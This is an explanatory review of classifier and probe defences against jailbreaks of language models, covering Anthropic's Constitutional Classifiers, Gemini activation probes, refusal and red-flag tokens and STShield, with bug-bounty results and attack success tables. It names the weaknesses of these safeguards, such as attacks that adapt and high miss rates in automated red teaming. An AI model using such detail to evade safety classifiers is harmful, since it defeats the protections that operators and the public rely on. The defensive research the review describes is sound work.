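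The system that people tested for thousands of hours was therefore not the one with low overhead. The automated test of the low-overhead system is still better evidence than most image detectors had, since it included new kinds of attack and some designed to defeat classifiers. But the attacks were a fixed set, so no attacker could adjust to the system's responses.

The researchers also estimate how much the prototype would hinder someone who needs help with many steps in a row. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at every step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. A jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next, and the questions differed greatly in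 difficulty, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest and only four answering the hardest.

Anthropic's later post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. The paper reports none, so the post may refer to a different round of testing.

### A larger classifier for suspicious exchanges only

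Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which scores the response together with the prompt because a response can look harmless without the prompt. This made jailbreaks harder to find but used 50% more compute than the older design.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and only the larger one can trigger a refusal. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking all traffic with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious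 place to save compute.

The final design uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe is a small classifier that takes another model's intermediate features, usually called activations in language models, as input. Metzen's detector did the same for images with a small convolutional network at one layer, whereas this probe uses every layer but only takes a weighted sum:

pₜ = sig(w · aₜ + b)

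where aₜ joins the activations of all layers at token t into one list. The protected model has already computed them. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for such a probe, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe is thus about 21,000 times cheaper.

### Training the probe

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which causes a problem at the start of a response. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss trains the probe to score that paragraph 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the probe learns to output 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this and to avoid isolated false alarms.

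They average the logits over 16 successive tokens, so one odd token can't set off an alarm. They also weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest logits.

If a harmful exchange has averaged logits of −4, −3 and 3 at three positions, the third position gets 99.7% of the weight and the loss is 0.06. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.37, mostly because of the two early positions, where nothing harmful had appeared yet. If the exchange were harmless, the same logits would give a weighted loss of 3.04, so a confident false alarm still produces a large loss.

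The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Leaving out layers, the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, and none of the recorded attacks was aimed at it.

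Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another external classifier's scores did. The detectors in the particle-physics study, by contrast, shared a design and inputs and tended to make the same mistakes.

In the final system, the probe passes on any exchange that it scores above a threshold. The verdict on that exchange then depends on a mixture of both logits:

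z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −3.0, the result is −0.8. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let this exchange through even though the probe scored it as suspicious.

### How the four designs compare

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on them. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage and the system would refuse about 500. Because the second stage would run on only 5.5% of traffic, it would use 0.055 units of compute on the scale above, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, and the probe would add almost none.

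A jailbreak counts as "high-risk" in the next table if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
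| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well documented. The paper's abstract reports a fortyfold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction relative to the older design is about 29-fold. If the older design added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new one would add less than 1%.

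The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two-classifier sequence refused less than the final system. The version listed for the ICLR conference gives the two-classifier sequence's figures, 0.036% and a 5.4-fold saving, as its main results. Still, any of these rates is far more practical than those of most image detectors. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack and the system catches it, a flag rate of 0.05% means that one flag in five is a real attack.

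The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one jailbreak of the final system in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounties and questions changed between rounds. The final system is probably at least as robust as the older one, but one jailbreak is too few to estimate the difference.

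Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older design were universal, at half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The 2025 prototype had the same two-classifier layout and yielded none, but it refused 44% of traffic. Much of its robustness may have come from refusing so much, although the underlying classifiers also differed. The bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak of the two-classifier sequence, but expert testers outside the programme found some with considerable effort. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

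### Activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models around the same time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they can closely resemble legitimate requests to test or repair a system. The probes take activations from one middle layer and score only the prompt.

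They concentrated on very long prompts. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that 100 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 each, all others score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.2, which triggers an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length in their long tests, the average score is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the harmful passage.

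Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but brings back the one from streamed responses, since more tokens mean more chances of a false alarm. As a compromise, the researchers' preferred probe averages the scores within every window of ten successive tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest average. The table shows error rates on three test sets. The last row gives the results for an ordinary Gemini model prompted to act as a detector.

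| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Probe, highest scores | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Probe, highest window average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

All three probes were trained only on short prompts. Training a more complex probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

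One variant of this probe performs better than Flash-Lite, the smallest language model tested, but worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the researchers' combined measure, which counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, the variant has an error of 2.50%, compared with 3.71% for Flash-Lite, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. These main results contradict the researchers' claim that the variant outperforms all the language models they tried. Its error is still impressively close to that of a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

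Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a larger model, but their probe can both pass and flag clear cases on its own. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold count as attacks, and the language model judges the rest. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

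Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The paper gives no refusal rates from that deployment, so its figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%. The preferred probe missed 42% of attacks from automated red teaming, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

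### Special tokens as an extra class

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier picks one of N classes. A token reserved for flagging attacks therefore closely corresponds to the extra class that Grosse and colleagues added to an image classifier.

*Refusal Tokens* (2024), an early version of the idea, marks refusals instead of attacks. It trains the model to begin each response with one of two new tokens, which indicate whether a refusal or an answer follows. The developer can then make the model stricter or more lenient, without retraining it, by changing a threshold on the refusal token's softmax probability.

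In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) use a reserved token to mark harmful content. They insert the token at a random position in harmful responses and train the model with three loss terms. The first raises the token's probability up to that position. The second keeps the text after the token close to what the original model would have written, and the third does the same for harmless conversations. The model can thus learn to recognize a harmful response without having to replace it with a refusal.

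The provider monitors the token's probability and flags the response when it exceeds 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model, even if the model never writes the token. This only works if the provider controls the output, since someone running the model privately could ignore the flag. The researchers measured false positives on 159 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.6%. That is too few prompts to show whether the method could reach the false-positive rates that Anthropic reports.

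In *STShield*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model produce one more token, "safe" or "harm", after its response. The system replaces a response marked "harm" with a refusal. Because the verdict has its own position, it doesn't compete with the words of the response the way an extra output class competes with the correct label. However, the system has to hold back the whole response until the model produces the verdict.

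The training data consist of 1,000 ordinary prompts, always with the verdict "safe", and 100 harmful instructions. For the harmful ones, training uses PGD, a method from image attacks. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can change by small amounts even though words cannot. PGD adjusts these numbers until the model produces a harmful response and also marks it as "safe". The model then trains on the result with the correct verdict, as in Metzen's dynamic training.

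They tested two open models with 50 harmful instructions per attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | With STShield | Llama-2-7B | With STShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% | 30% | 100% | 12% |
| AdvPrompter | 100% | 34% | 98% | 0% |
| PAIR | 36% | 18% | 18% | 2% |
| TAP | 28% | 22% | 18% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% | 28% | 6% | 10% |

STShield reduced the attack success rate in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, the number of successful attacks rose from three to five. STShield added at most 0.03 seconds per response, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for Llama Guard, a separate language model that checks responses. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly on a standard test, from 6.54 to 6.24 for Vicuna and from 6.26 to 6.08 for Llama.

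The success rates come from a crude rule that counts any response without a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues used the same rule to choose the verdicts in training, so the table partly measures how well the model learned the rule. A vague or useless answer to a harmful question would count as harmful in both training and evaluation. When they left ordinary prompts out of training in another experiment, the system blocked every attack but also every harmless request.
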